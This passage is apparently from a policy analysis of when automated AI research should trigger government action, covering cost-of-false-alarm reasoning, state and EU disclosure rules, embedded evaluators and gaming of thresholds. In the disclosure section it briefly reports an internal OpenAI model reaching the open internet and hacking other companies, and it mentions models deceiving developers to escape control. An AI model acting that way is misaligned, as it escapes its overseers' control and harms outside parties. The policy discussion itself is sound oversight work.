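The published evidence doesn't clearly satisfy either trigger, but it comes close enough for reasonable people to disagree.

METR put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. If the horizon then doubled every four months, it would reach two working weeks (about 80 hours) around January 2027, and if it doubled every 89 days, it would have reached that length around the end of October 2026. But these projections are for tidy tasks and a 50% success rate, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of real research tasks lasting two to four hours.

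Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite a more impressive result in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Anthropic gave its models and two human researchers five to seven days each to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%. This is strong evidence that the models can work autonomously for about a week, but it comes from a single problem in the company's own experiment.

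As for the other trigger, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research by August 2026, according to the company's own rating. With another six months of equal growth, that share would be just past half in February 2027. Whether the trigger has been met also depends on what counts as "substantially automated". A company where AI writes nearly all the code and people choose every experiment is well past 50% by lines of code, but could be far below it by decisions.

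More data may not settle the matter. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange the work of AI research as a ladder from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and warn that evidence of progress there may appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest watching how fast AI climbs the lower rungs.

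A review takes little effort, so a disputed trigger is enough reason to hold one. More demanding steps require comparing the downsides of acting with those of waiting.

### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose a hospital group hears that a new AI model may be able to break into its systems. A repair programme would take ten months and cost $200,000 a month, or $2 million in all. If the danger is real, each month of delay adds $3.8 million in damage from attacks. The group can start now or wait ten months, by which time attacks on other hospitals would make the danger obvious. These figures are invented, but the same method works with other figures.

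Starting now wastes $2 million if the danger isn't real. Waiting costs an extra $38 million if it is. With *p* as the probability that the danger is real, *F* as the cost of a false alarm and *L* as the cost of a late start, acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*) = 2 / (2 + 38) = 5%.

The group doesn't need a very reliable signal to reach 5%. Suppose it initially thinks the danger is 3% likely. A test then gives a worrying result that appears 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 11%. The group should act on such results because 11% is above the 5% threshold, even though about nine in ten of them would be false alarms.

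Being able to stop also matters. Suppose better tests will settle the question in a month, and waiting that long costs $3.8 million if the danger is real.

| Choice | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost of waiting if the danger is real | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, or wait ten months for attacks | $2 million | $38 million | 5% |
| Sign a contract for the whole programme that the group can't cancel, or wait a month for tests | $2 million | $3.8 million | 34% |
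| Start now with the right to cancel after a month, or wait a month for tests | $0.2 million | $3.8 million | 5% |

The last two rows involve the same repairs and the same danger, but the right to cancel lowers the required probability from 34% to 5% because the group risks only one month's spending before it learns more. Officials can apply the same reasoning when they list vulnerable equipment, train staff or reserve places with a testing laboratory.

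This method is easy to abuse. If the group put the cost of a late start at $2 billion, it would act at a probability of 0.1%, and a large enough imagined catastrophe would justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that the harms of overreacting are real but hard to see, since nobody can count the research that a bad rule discouraged. A rule can also favour big companies that can afford to comply, or hamper people who use AI for defence. *F* should include these harms, even if the estimates are rough.

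Fist and colleagues deal with the problem by looking for "low-regret" policies, of which better cybersecurity is a clear example. Such policies would target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. They also shouldn't penalise the more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

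Deliberately slowing AI research is a much bigger step than a repair programme. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Fist and colleagues would first define which automated research is dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety work or customer products. They warn that slowing AI could delay benefits such as new medicines, so a slowdown would require far stronger evidence than a repair programme.

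### What companies must disclose about internal models

The earliest signals come from inside AI companies, and the law gives outsiders only limited access to them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has similar provisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main duties in both apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

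In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risks" to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies may choose another, and the Commission could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

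| Rules | What a company reports, including before release | Who receives it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same summaries | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
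| | Critical safety incidents | The same office | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and code | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria | European Commission | Two weeks after the company knows |
| | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | The Commission's AI Office | Generally by the time the model goes on the market |
| | Serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

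Both states also require a company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The short deadlines mostly apply to harm that has already happened. A "critical safety incident" in the two state laws generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control. A model's ability to hack hospitals doesn't qualify by itself. Fist and colleagues point out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

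News of a dangerous capability would therefore have to come through the quarterly summaries, which can easily arrive too late. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. A quarterly report scheduled independently of the model has slightly less than an even chance of going out during that period. Even then, it would reach state officials and not the hospitals. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, but both states exempt them from public-records requests.

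The public learns more at release, because both states require companies to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they make a new model available to others. Toner and colleagues add that the EU rules may not cover internal use outside the EU.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could learn of a capability much sooner. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both pledges are voluntary. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, which began a month before Amodei's pledge, are the best example of what such access can produce. The main weakness of this access is that the company can decide which evidence the evaluators may publish, as Anthropic did with METR.

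A company could make its pledge on embedded evaluators more binding by writing it into its safety framework. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework, including how they use outside assessors, and to comply with it. If the company then broke the pledge, New York could fine it up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for later ones. The company could still drop the pledge, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

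Fist and colleagues propose a public version, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would place its own staff in AI companies. They want Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Government staff could warn other agencies before a release, which a private evaluator under a confidentiality agreement might not be free to do.

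### Secrecy and gaming

Companies object that disclosure would reveal commercial secrets and help rivals go faster, which was Anthropic's reason for cutting METR's evidence. Fist and colleagues reply that most leading companies in the US and China probably already understand the general technical trends. They also think the public interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the company's commercial interest, though they would keep some breakthroughs out of public view. Their reply works well for headline figures, such as the gap between a company's best internal and best public models, but less well for the causes of a speed-up, which rivals would most like to know.

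Toner and colleagues suggest handling this difference with two levels of disclosure, in which sensitive details go to the government and general figures go to the public. They consider data on the gap between internal and public models especially feasible to collect. Workshop participants with government experience worried that a strict legal duty might lead companies, which already share a good deal with officials informally, to let their lawyers decide what to share. Partly for that reason, participants did not agree on how much disclosure should be compulsory. Fist and colleagues would keep disclosure of technical metrics voluntary but require companies to disclose how they manage risk, what incidents they have had and what behaviour they train into their models.

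Companies can also game a threshold. Suppose AI may lead no more than half of a company's research, and the true share is 60%. The company could have an employee click "approve" on a third of the AI-led projects and report 40%, without changing the research. The state laws make this possible because each company defines its own danger thresholds, although it mustn't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Gaming is harder when officials compare several measures, such as the metrics GovAI proposed. In this example, people would spend hardly any more time on review, and AI agents would use no less computing power. Employees would also know about the gaming, which is why both groups support stronger whistleblower protections.

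Some bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require companies to report some capabilities before any harm occurs. For example, a company would have to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research.
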